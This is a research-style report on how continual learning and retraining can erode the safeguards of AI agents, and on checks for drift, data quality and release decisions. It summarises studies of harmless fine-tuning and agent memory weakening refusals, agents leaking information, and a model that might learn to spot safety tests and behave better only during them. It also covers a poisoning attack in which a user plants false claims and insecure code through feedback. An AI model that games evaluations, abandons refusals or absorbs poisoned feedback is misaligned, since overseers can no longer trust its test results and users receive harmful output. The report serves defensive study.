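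Skill matters less when a model only has to answer a written request. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Most training runs used only 1,600 harmless examples, yet compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the versions. Among the seven main models, training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs that adjusted only a small add-on to the weights. Training on maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact.

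Compliance also varied when the team repeated a run with the same model and data but a different random seed, typically by 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26. A developer who retrains every night therefore can't assume that each new version will refuse as reliably as the last, even if the data are similar.

Cao and colleagues then asked whether the models had stopped recognising harmful requests or had merely stopped refusing them. They fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the internal activity for harmful requests was more like that for harmless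 ones, and in versions with weakened refusals the probe typically missed 39% of harmful requests.

A probe shows that information is present in a model but not whether the model uses it. Even so, the result suggests that the model still recognized harm, but that this recognition became less likely to lead to refusal. *DataShield* (2026) similarly found that harmless fine-tuning makes a model more compliant in general without impairing its perception of harm.

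The subject of the training data doesn't reliably predict the risk. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B kept refusing harmful requests after training on the maths dataset GSM8K, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety for the same model and dataset. Differences in training settings or safety tests may explain the disagreement.

These experiments only partly resemble live retraining, because the data came from prepared datasets and each model went through one short training run. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) is closer to a correction a company might make after complaints. It trains a model to answer harmless requests that it had wrongly refused, and examines when the model also starts answering harmful ones. Even there, the researchers had reworded the harmless requests so that the model would refuse them.

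Training on a narrow task can also change behaviour elsewhere. Shao and colleagues cite Betley and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on insecure code misbehaved in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. That study used deliberately bad examples, so it does not represent ordinary retraining well.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) used artificial records of agents working with tools, which are more relevant to deployed agents. Llama 3.3 70B leaked information in 4.6% of test runs before training and in about 24% after training on adversarial records, whether or not the researchers had filtered out harmful actions. After training on benign records, it leaked information in 15.5% of runs. The effect may be limited to certain situations, because the test scenario gave the model a political goal and separate tests found no scheming.

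### When only the memory changes

An agent's behaviour can become less safe while its weights stay the same. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents complete harmless web and household tasks in simulation and save what they learned as notes. On each later step, the agent received the three most relevant notes. The team tested seven models on three sets of harmful tasks. In all 21 comparisons, the agents carried out more harmful tasks after gaining experience. On one web benchmark, the share they carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

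A longer prompt can itself change a model's behaviour, so the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. In a version of the experiment where agents kept adding notes as they worked, GPT-4o carried out 51% of harmful tasks with the notes and 38% with the extra instructions, so the content of the notes accounted for the difference. Most notes described how to get something done, such as opening a container and placing an object inside, and gave no guidance on when to stop.

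Part of the increase came from greater skill, as in Hahm and colleagues' results. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of newly unsafe cases occurred mainly because the notes helped the agent format its output correctly, which let it finish a task it had previously failed.

Shao and colleagues found a larger effect with SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to the similarly named SEAgent. It used a 480-billion-parameter model, and its strategies came from three rounds of work on 50 software problems. With these strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of malware requests, down from 99.4%, and produced working malware for 20.6%, up from 0.6%. This result is more worrying than the one for Absolute-Zero because SE-Agent had strong safeguards at the start.

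Memory can also make an agent unsafe suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as a way to please customers. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. This was a single simulation with ten test questions at each check, so it shows that one episode can have this effect, but not how often.

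Automatic changes to the workflow had a similar result. Software searched for 20 rounds for the workflow that scored best on coding problems, and the refusal rate for malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow generated three answers and chose among them. For malware requests, the selection step tended to pick the most complete answer, which was also the most harmful.

The results for tools are harder to interpret. Across eight models, agents that created and reused their own tools behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the 25 test cases on average. This shows that agents write and use tools carelessly, but the experiment can't show whether experience made them careless because it didn't compare them with less experienced agents.

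### How much of the evidence concerns weights?

| Study | What changed | Source of the experience | Learned from its own attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, Absolute-Zero | Weights | Coding problems the model invented | Yes |
| Shao and colleagues, SEAgent | Weights | Practice tasks on a computer | Yes |
| Hahm and colleagues | Weights | Prepared demonstrations | No |
| Cao and colleagues | Weights | Public datasets | No |
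| Zhao and colleagues | Memory | Harmless web and household tasks | Yes |
| Shao and colleagues, SE-Agent | Memory | Software problems | Yes |

There is strong evidence that harmless data can weaken a model's refusals by changing its weights, but most of it comes from one-off fine-tuning on data that someone else prepared. Most of the evidence about agents learning from their own work concerns memory rather than weight changes. Absolute-Zero and SEAgent update the weights based on the agent's own attempts, but they learned from practice tasks, not from customers.

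None of these experiments followed a product through successive retrainings on live data. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* and found little evidence about whether safety holds when an agent resumes learning after a repair. The experiments' findings are also hard to apply to warehouse robots, whose safeguards have more to do with speed and distance from people than with refusing requests.

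### Why test results expire

An independent evaluator's report is useful only if customers get the model that the evaluator tested. CodeBot, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's example of an assistant that keeps learning, could change after testing in several ways. It might learn more about attacking software from conversations with legitimate security researchers. It might also refuse fewer requests. Many users who object to a refusal by saying they are security professionals are telling the truth, so a model trained to satisfy users may learn to give in whenever someone objects. Or it might learn to recognise safety tests by their style and behave more carefully during them. Testing more often wouldn't necessarily solve this last problem, because the test conversations could become training data.

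Experiments by Cao and colleagues suggest that the results of a refusal test can go out of date quickly. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 points over 200 training steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps. At eight examples per step, those 25 steps used only 200 examples, far fewer than a popular assistant collects in a day.

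Fast retraining can still leave time for testing. Cursor tested each version of Composer before release, even at five-hour intervals, so the limit there is the resources needed to repeat a thorough evaluation. Test results can also become outdated when only the agent's memory changes. A test of SE-Agent without its stored strategies would have missed the whole drop in refusals.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explains how developers lose control over what a model generalises from its training. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that teach bad habits and add examples of good conduct. After release, the agent's job becomes another phase of training, in which the goal is to do well at that job. The post compares the agent to people whose work changes them, such as staff who bill by the hour and become less honest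 about their time. Developers would struggle to predict which habits an agent will carry over to other tasks, because they don't choose the data and don't fully understand how models generalise.

The post also argues that safety measures would lose their "last-mover advantage". At present, safety training comes last, so it can correct whatever a model learned earlier. If an agent keeps learning from its work, that later training could undo the correction. The agent could also pick up dangerous knowledge that developers had removed from its original training data. A malicious user could supply that knowledge one piece at a time, which would be harder for a filter to catch than a complete dataset.

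This forecast is based on how training works, not on observed failures. According to the post, it is somewhat unlikely that companies will publicly offer agents whose updates are both unlimited and unreadable, but open-source versions will probably appear.

### Limiting and reading the updates

The LessWrong post argues that the risks are much smaller if updates are bounded, so that the agent can't move far from the version developers tested, and legible, so that people can read what it has learned. Notes in plain language are legible and give monitoring software more to inspect. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) also recommends small, limited edits to an agent's stored instructions.

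Readable notes may not be enough, however. Every note in Zhao and colleagues' main experiment came from a harmless task. A reviewer would find nothing to delete in instructions for opening a cabinet and putting something inside, but a collection of such notes still made agents more likely to act. When Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Storing examples of refusals worked better at limiting harm in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

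For weights, the Oxford piece suggests "drift bounds", which would trigger a new evaluation if a model moved too far from the tested version. Deciding what to measure is difficult. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, internal activity just before the answer changed a lot even in models that kept refusing, so a simple distance limit could raise many false alarms. A limit on the part of the network that controls refusals would be more useful. *RefusalGuard* restricts training in roughly this way. In training on GSM8K, it preserved safety much better than ordinary fine-tuning and kept maths performance competitive.

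The Oxford piece also proposes checking directly, after each update, whether a model's refusal mechanisms are still intact. Cao and colleagues' probes show that the result of such a check depends on where it is made. A monitor that read only the end of the user's request would have passed all 138 models, including those that complied with most harmful requests.

### Repeating the safety training

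Another option is to repeat some safety training after every update, which would restore its last-mover advantage. The LessWrong post suggests a small amount of daily character training, which reinforces the values a developer wants a model to have, before each new version is deployed.

Shao and colleagues gave one Absolute-Zero model a single round of safety training. Its share of safe answers on HarmBench had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5%, and the extra training raised it to 62.75%. They call the repair partial, but the remaining gap is only five answers out of 400, which could easily be chance. More seriously, the model didn't resume self-training afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the repair would last or whether small losses would build up over many cycles.

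Repeating safety training has a drawback, because safety training can make a model worse at reasoning. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found a smaller loss when the model trained on its own answers with detailed feedback. Repetition is also less promising when live feedback rewards harm. This was the case in Williams and colleagues' simulations, where adding safety examples achieved little. Repetition should work better when the loss of caution is only a side effect of retraining.

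A developer could instead make the original safety training harder to undo. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a method for finding weights whose safety score stays high when later training changes them. In tests on two families of models, the method better preserved the score during later fine-tuning on Alpaca.

### Do some kinds of training leave safeguards intact?

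Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that safeguards can survive if a model learns by trial and error from rewards that software can check, such as whether a maths answer is correct. Their theory describes the best policy under such training as

$$p^*(r \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)\, e^{g_x(r)/\beta},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's chance of taking approach $r$ to request $x$, $g_x(r)$ is that approach's chance of success, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Approaches that succeed more often become more common. Safety changes only if safe approaches succeed more or less often than unsafe ones. A harmful request has no correct maths answer, so every approach to it earns zero and the model's response should stay the same. The coding agent that asks before deleting files doesn't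 meet this condition, because asking lowers its success rate.

The theory treats each request separately, but in a real network, training on one request changes the weights that handle all the others. Cho and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss of safety when the condition fails, but it guarantees little with the weak penalties they used. If the original model succeeds half the time, the limit is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so any loss of safety would fall within it.

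In their experiments, the rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 points after training on checkable rewards but rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The first average includes maths models that started out very unsafe and improved, but models already trained as assistants got slightly worse. On the largest test, with 1,000 harmful requests, the 32-billion-parameter assistant's rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after training on checkable rewards. Two supervised versions of the same assistant reached 27.5% and 50.3%, but other teams had trained them on different data, so the method may not account for the whole difference.

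Checkable rewards therefore seem to do less damage, but they don't guarantee safety. Absolute-Zero's safety declined even though it also learned from code that software could check. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found a weakness in models trained by trial and error to use a search engine. These models usually turned harmful requests into harmless searches. But if something prompted them to search before they could refuse, the safety of their searches fell by up to 68.6% compared with the original models. The researchers added a penalty whenever the model's internal activity moved in a direction associated with harmful searches. Training with this penalty restored the original level of safety without reducing accuracy, and it used only harmless data.

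## What should be checked before retraining starts?

An agent will learn from false labels and faulty sensor data even if the training method leaves its safeguards intact. Before retraining, a developer can check whether there is a good reason to retrain and whether the new records are fit to train on.

### Detecting a change in a sensor stream

A common trigger for retraining is drift, a lasting change in the data an agent receives or in what those data mean. Sensor readings also vary from moment to moment, so software has to distinguish drift from noise.

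One long-established method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), adds up small deviations until chance is an unlikely explanation. Suppose the average brightness of a robot's camera images is normally 50, with a standard deviation of 5. For each reading $x_i$, the software calculates $y_i = (x_i - 50)/5$, the number of standard deviations above normal, and updates a running total:

$$C_i = \max(0,\; C_{i-1} + y_i - k).$$

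The constant $k$ is usually half the shift that engineers want to detect. Subtracting it each time keeps small random deviations from building up. The software raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit $h$. A second total tracks readings below normal in the same way.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, works through a simulated example with $k = \tfrac12$ and $h = 5$. The running total is 0.14 at the seventh reading, after which the true average rises from 50 to about 56.5.

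| Reading | Value | Standard deviations above normal | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm comes at reading 12, the fifth after the change. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm only when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from normal, would have raised none in the example's 15 readings. On average, CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 readings, compared with 44 for the simpler rule. The simpler rule is slightly faster for very large shifts.

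With these settings, CUSUM also raises a false alarm about once every 465 readings. A robot that took one reading a minute would have about three false alarms a day, and a fleet of 100 would have about 300. False alarms might be more frequent with real cameras, because the calculation assumes that readings are independent, while consecutive images tend to resemble each other.

### A broken camera needs repair

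An alarm shows that the data have changed, but not why. Sometimes the world has changed and the model is out of date. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) discusses software that predicts the temperature of a ship's motor and looks for faults by comparing the prediction with the measured temperature. If new fans cool the motor better, the predictions become too high, and a motor that is starting to overheat may look normal. Retraining on data from after the change is then a sensible response.

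Retraining is the wrong response to a faulty sensor. Suppose a knock shifts one robot's camera, so that every package appears 2 cm to the left of its true position and the robot starts to miss. Retraining on its records could teach the policy to reach 2 cm further to the right, and that robot's success rate would recover. But if the whole fleet shares the policy, robots with good cameras could start to miss, and so would the first robot once a technician straightened its camera. If a lens were so badly scratched that the images no longer showed the edges of the packages, retraining couldn't even restore that robot's success rate.

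*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) calls adapting to corrupted data "an error rather than a repair". According to *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025), a paper on networks of small sensors, calibration is ultimately the only cure for sensor drift, although software can estimate and correct some of it in the meantime.

A robot can check its sensors against something that doesn't change. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that automated laboratories regularly measure reference materials among their samples. If an alarm goes off, the laboratory should pause, set aside all observations since the last valid check, recalibrate, and measure the references again before resuming. A warehouse robot could look at a printed marker in a fixed position every hour. If the marker seems to have moved, the camera is probably at fault and the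 last hour's records are suspect. If the marker looks normal and other robots report the same change, the packages or the lighting have probably changed. These checks take a little working time, and the robot loses up to an hour of data whenever one fails.

The agent may also have caused the change. If a new version picks the easiest packages first, the piles it leaves become harder to pick from, and the software detects drift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that ordinary detectors can't distinguish this from other kinds of drift, and proposes one that can. Retraining may not help, because each update can introduce further drift. A developer can test for this cause by releasing a new version at some sites before others. If the piles get harder to pick from at each site soon after the new version arrives, that version is probably responsible, and engineers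 should examine how it chooses packages.

### Should an alarm start retraining?

A fixed schedule can be a better way to start retraining than a detector, because detectors often raise false alarms. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two approaches in 3,933 simulated runs, each with a limited number of retrainings. When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, a fixed schedule beat both an error-rate trigger and a statistical detector after sudden and gradual changes, by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on synthetic data. The error-rate trigger used most of its retrainings on noise before the real change arrived, and the statistical detector tended to miss gradual changes. The triggers did better than the schedule only when conditions alternated between two states.

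Dasari used simple linear classifiers, so the size of these effects may not carry over to robots. But *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) also found that one detector never fired on its test data while others fired constantly. Some real changes are also harmless. In credit-card transactions that Dasari examined, 190 of 428 input features had shifted, but the model's performance didn't consistently get worse.

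Sadeghian and colleagues propose a stricter rule. Their system retrains only if a drift detector has fired, enough recent labels are available and measured performance has fallen. If there is evidence of drift but the other conditions aren't met, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model in service. It retrained before the change actually occurred only an eighth to a third as often as a system that retrained at every alarm.

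When retraining took few resources, systems that retrained freely did better overall than these more cautious ones. However, the scoring treated every wrong prediction as equally serious, which is more appropriate for a system that predicts electricity prices than for a robot arm that could injure someone.

A schedule also has a weakness, because it starts retraining even when the records come from a broken camera. A developer could therefore let the schedule start retraining and use alarms to stop it until someone has found the cause of the alarm. A false alarm would then delay retraining instead of triggering a needless update.

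### Where each record came from, and whether it is possible

Each logged episode should have a record of its origin, including the agent version, the robot and site, the last sensor calibration, and whether a person took over. A developer who discovers a faulty camera can then find and exclude the affected episodes. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a textbook chapter on AI systems that process personal data, stresses that when monitoring software can trigger retraining automatically, engineers must be able to trace what changed and return to an earlier version.

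Such notes take up little storage, but they help only after someone has found a fault. If the agent has already trained on the affected episodes, the developer still has to go back to an earlier version and retrain it without them.

Software can reject some bad records immediately. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al., 2019) describes a system at Google that does this. Engineers write down what each field should contain, such as its type and permitted range, and the software compares each new batch of data with that description. For a robot arm, this would catch a missing depth image, a joint angle the arm can't reach, or a distance recorded in millimetres instead of metres. The checks take little computing time, but engineers have to update the description whenever they change a sensor, or the software will reject good data. The checks also wouldn't catch the camera that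 is 2 cm out of place, because its readings are still plausible.

Discarding invalid records can teach an agent to produce more of them. Cursor's coding agent learned to make broken tool calls because Cursor discarded those examples from training. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) took a better approach in its experiments on office and research assistants, giving an agent a reward of zero if it didn't deliver its work as a valid file. Developers should exclude records spoiled by a sensor fault, but count a record as a failure if the agent's own action made it invalid.

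### Random samples, quotas and quarantine

A record with plausible values can still have a false label, as with the factory robot whose log labeled a part good whenever the robot passed it. To find such errors, people need to label a random sample of episodes without seeing the agent's verdict. Checking only the cases where the agent had low confidence would miss its confident mistakes. If people check 300 random episodes and find no false labels, the true error rate is probably below 1%. This takes ten hours at two minutes per episode, and it could easily miss a much rarer error.

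A training set can become lopsided even when its labels are correct. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) retrained small customer-service agents every night on conversations that had truly succeeded. About three quarters of these concerned airline bookings, where the agents succeeded most often. After 30 days, the larger agent's success rate on airline tasks had risen from 28% to 35%, but its rate across all tasks had fallen from 23% to 13%. Most of the loss was in phone support, which it had never practised. These results are only suggestive, because there were just three runs and the tests were small.

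A quota can reserve part of each training set for old and rare cases, as in the robot experiments where replaying old demonstrations prevented forgetting. This leaves less room for new data, so the agent adapts more slowly. Someone also has to decide which cases to include and remove those that no longer apply, such as pictures of a conveyor that the warehouse has replaced. Kongsilp did not test whether balanced replay would have prevented the agents' decline.

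Another check is for episodes unlike any the developer has seen before. Software can compare each new episode's images and movements with those of stored episodes and quarantine it if even the closest match is too different. A person then decides whether it shows a useful new skill, a sensor fault or a dangerous shortcut. For the 96-robot fleet, quarantining the strangest 1% of a day's episodes would mean reviewing about 98, which would take a little over three hours at two minutes each.

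The comparison has to cover movements as well as images. When the imaginary warehouse arm learned to press bags against the side wall, the bags looked ordinary, so checking only the images would have missed the new grip. Quarantine also works poorly against slow change, because each episode may closely resemble the one before. Its greatest drawback is that it holds back unfamiliar situations, which are often the ones the agent most needs to learn from. If reviewers fall behind, the agent will keep practising what it already knows.

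### How one user can affect everyone

Users can also produce unusual data deliberately. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. Lee (2016) reported for the BBC that Microsoft apologised but didn't explain the precise vulnerability. Microsoft published so little about how Tay learned that outsiders can't tell whether users changed the underlying model or merely got the chatbot to repeat their words. People still often cite Tay as a warning about systems that learn from users.

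*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It tested whether a user with no special access could plant false claims in a model that other people use. The simulated attacker could only write prompts and vote on the replies. In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker and the rest were ordinary feedback. After training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed that the model had learned false claims.

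Planted facts were much less likely to appear when the model answered in its own words. In an early test, they appeared in only 16% of answers, even when the attacker supplied half of the 10,000 training examples. Insecure code was a more serious problem. After training on just 200 poisoned examples, the model produced it in 60% of open-ended programming answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than teaching it a new fact. They tested models with about 7 billion parameters, and commercial services may have defences that the experiments didn't include.

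The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In the financial-news test, the attack still had a 73% success rate with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. This is probably because the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and doesn't counteract them. A company therefore can't rely on feedback from millions of honest users to cancel out an attacker's.

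The obvious defence is to limit how many examples one user can contribute. The limit should be a fixed number because a percentage would allow each user more examples as the training set grew. A 1% cap would let one user supply 20 examples in a set of 2,000, but 1,000 in a set of 100,000. With a cap of five examples per account, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply 200. This makes an attack harder but not impossible, and it discards feedback from honest people who use the product heavily. A similar cap on each warehouse would keep one site with a bad camera from dominating a fleet's training data, but it would also limit what the fleet learned from a site with unusual packages.

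### One attempt and one verdict

All these checks leave less usable data, and good labels are often scarce already. Someone who asks an assistant for a report will usually judge one version and move on. In their November 2026 study, Tan and colleagues imposed this limit on agents working through 1,800 research tasks and 2,000 office tasks. The agent made one live attempt at each task and received one score with a comment from a simulated user.

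To find out how other approaches would have worked, the researchers saved the starting files for each task. When the computer was free, the agent made seven more attempts in separate copies, without touching the user's files. A frozen copy of the original model wrote a scoring guide based on the task, the live attempt and the user's feedback, then used it to score the extra attempts. Training favoured the attempts that scored above their group's average.

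The average score on new research tasks rose from 21.3 to 41.2, compared with 37.0 for an agent that learned only from its live attempts. On office tasks, the average rose from 40.2 to 46.8, compared with 44.5 for the agent that learned only from live attempts. The extra attempts helped, but much of the improvement on research tasks came from live feedback alone.

The frozen model usually scored the extra attempts too generously. Overscoring every attempt equally does little harm, because training compares attempts within a group. If three attempts should score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 but are given 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the differences between them are still correct. The danger is that the model overrates one kind of bad attempt more than the others. Tan and colleagues proved that if these uneven errors never exceed $\epsilon$, the attempt with the highest score is at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the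 best one. With errors of up to 0.1, extra attempts are guaranteed to help if the best of them is expected to beat a single attempt by more than 0.2.

This method suits software better than robots because it requires recreating the same starting conditions. A computer can restore a folder of files exactly, but outside a simulator, workers can't rebuild the same pile of packages seven times. The user in these experiments was also unusually well informed, since it judged each result against a detailed list of requirements.

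### Can an AI judge supply the labels?

If an AI judge could label every episode reliably, feedback would no longer be scarce. Kongsilp tested several judges over 127 long runs. In most, a small model attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop and retrained each night on the attempts that its judge accepted. Scores on new tasks started at about 13 out of 100. With a judge that had access to the true outcomes, the agent reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the agent judged its own work, it averaged 55 after a week but only 27 after two. In a year-long test where the self-judging agent also received the user's comments, its score peaked at 52 in the first week and ended the year at 5.

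Self-judging agents accepted many failures as successes, which may explain the decline. The comparison with the agent that had a perfect judge isn't entirely fair, because only the self-judging agents retried failed tasks and learned from the retries. Nearly all the improvement also came from learning one narrow skill, completing a purchase instead of browsing until time ran out.

Tan and colleagues had better results with self-assigned scores than Kongsilp. The number of tasks doesn't explain the difference, because Kongsilp's agents declined after about 200 tasks, while Tan's were still improving after many more. Two differences between the judges may matter more. Tan's judge was a frozen copy of the agent, so training couldn't change its standards, though it would still have the blind spots the agent started with. Kongsilp's self-judge changed every night along with the agent. Each of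 Tan's scoring guides also drew on feedback from a user who had inspected the result.

Kongsilp also tried a separate, frozen judge that was given only the user's request and reaction. One version accepted attempts as successful when users thanked the agent for trying but left without buying anything. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, which cut such mistakes from 15.8% to 1.0% on recorded reactions. In four of five runs, the agent then scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the result with the perfect judge. By day 60, scores in those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of the attempts the agents learned from were failures. The agents were learning from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp could not establish whether that caused the decline.

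The data from the first night mattered a great deal. In 20 runs with separate judges, seven agents learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven had scores of 3 or below at the end of the first two weeks. No run had more than six accepted attempts on the first night, so a person could have checked them all in minutes.

A judge also can't learn from users' reactions what the users themselves didn't know. In the customer-service tests, customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed the right booking in the database, and they often thanked it sincerely after it had failed. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger agent's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. A judge therefore needs evidence of the outcome from a source other than the agent or an uninformed user, such as the database itself. For a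 warehouse robot, this could be a scale that confirms the package arrived. If the same camera is used to guide the arm and to check whether the pick succeeded, one fault can cause both a failed pick and a wrong label.

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce bad labels when the agent usually fails. In Kongsilp's preliminary test on retail customer service, the judge accepted 50% of successful conversations and 6% of failed ones. If an agent succeeds in 11 of 100 tasks, this judge will accept about 5.5 successes and 5.3 failures, so nearly half of the agent's training examples will be wrong. If the agent succeeds in 90, only about 1% will be wrong. Human labels are therefore most valuable for new and difficult tasks, where the agent still fails often.

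## What must a new version show before it replaces the old one?

Retraining on clean data can still produce a bad candidate. In the phone-packaging experiments, people labelled every episode, yet retraining with only four robots made the policy worse. Developers therefore have to test each candidate before it controls a working machine. They usually test it on known cases first, then compare it with the current version using real tasks, a simulator or the current version's old records.

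### Known cases and paired trials

A regression suite is a fixed set of cases that the agent must still handle after every update. For a warehouse arm, it might include a glossy bag, a thin carton of glassware and examples of every failure engineers have fixed. For a coding agent, it should also include requests that the agent must refuse. The developer rejects a new version that fails a critical case, however well it does elsewhere.

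The suite is quick to run, but it covers only situations that somebody thought to include. If engineers add the same failed episode to both the suite and the training data, the candidate may pass because it has learned that one episode. The suite should therefore contain other examples of the same problem.

Paired trials cover more ground. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks from the same starting conditions, and the developer counts the tasks on which they differ. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, the candidate succeeds at 155 that the old version failed and fails at 119 that the old version completed. Its success rate is 3.6 points higher. If $b$ is the share of tasks that improved, $c$ the share that got worse and $n$ the number of tasks, the standard error of the difference is

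$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}},$$

or about 1.65 points here. If success rates were around 40% to 45% and each version had its own 1,000 tasks, the standard error would be about 2.2 points. Matching the paired trial's precision would then take about 1,800 tasks per version.

The paired results also show that 119 tasks got worse, which the average does not show. *SAGE* (2026) describes a gate for edits to an agent's stored skills. The gate compares results task by task, counts losses more heavily than wins, and accepts an edit only if the wins are reliable. It reduced the rate of regressions to zero on two benchmarks, from 36.5% and 42.8% with a gate that used only the average.

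A developer who releases every candidate with a higher average score will often be misled by chance. With 100 paired tasks and the same amount of disagreement, the standard error is about 5 points, so a candidate that is actually 2 points worse will get the higher score about 35% of the time. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tested this rule on three benchmarks and two models and found that, on average, 45.59% of the accepted updates were worse than the versions they replaced. Requiring statistical evidence before accepting an update reduced this to 2.78% and still produced a large overall improvement. These updates changed the prompts and tools around a model, not its weights, but chance can mislead a developer in the same way when the weights change.

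Exact pairing is difficult with robots, but workers in a test cell can get close by testing both versions on the same packages and alternating between them every few minutes, so that lighting changes or suction cup wear affect both versions.

### Testing in simulation

A simulator can restore a scene exactly and include dangers that nobody would stage in a warehouse, such as a person reaching under a moving arm.

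Replaying recorded data is not enough to test a new version, because the recording stops being accurate as soon as the new version acts differently from the old one. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses closed-loop simulation instead. If the new version brakes sharply, the simulated cars around it respond, and it must then handle their response.

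A simulator can be wrong about the physical world. If simulated bags never tear, for example, a robot arm that presses bags against the conveyor wall could pass the test with a grip that tears real bags. Engineers can run the old version in the simulator and check that it fails as often, and in the same ways, as it did in real use. A match makes the simulator more credible for familiar movements, but new movements may depend on parts of the simulation that nobody has checked.

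### Estimating a new policy's performance from old records

A developer can sometimes estimate how well a candidate would perform without running it at all, by using records of the old policy's work. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, showed how to turn such an estimate into a test for release. Each recorded episode gets a weight based on how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions:

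$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the agent took in situation $s_t$, and the product runs over all $T$ steps. An episode that the new policy would produce twice as often as the old one gets a weight of 2. Multiplying each episode's score by its weight gives a value $X_i$, and the average $\bar{X}$ of these values estimates the new policy's average score.

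An estimate can be too high by luck, so the test uses a lower bound. The simplest one that Thomas and colleagues used is

$$\bar{X} - t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of episodes, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weighted scores and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. For a risk of 5% and a large log, $t$ is about 1.65. The developer releases the candidate only if this bound is higher than a chosen level, such as the old policy's average score.

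Suppose a robot uses grip A for 80% of picks and grip B for 20%. A works 80% of the time and B works 90%, so the robot succeeds in 82% of picks. A candidate policy that reverses the proportions would succeed in 88%. To estimate that rate from the old policy's picks, each pick with A gets a weight of 0.25 and each pick with B a weight of 4. With 1,000 recorded picks, the lower confidence bound on the candidate's success rate would typically be about 80%. That is below 82%, so the old policy would stay in use even though the candidate is better. With 4,000 picks, the bound would be about 84% and the candidate would pass.

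The bound weakens as the new policy departs from the old because a few heavily weighted episodes then dominate the estimate. The problem is much worse in long episodes because the weights multiply with each choice. A common rule of thumb is to estimate the amount of useful data by dividing the number of episodes by their average squared weight. Suppose each episode involves 20 choices of grip. If the new policy uses grip B for 25% of choices, compared with the old policy's 20%, then 1,000 recorded episodes are worth about 730. If it uses B for 80%, they are worth far less than one.

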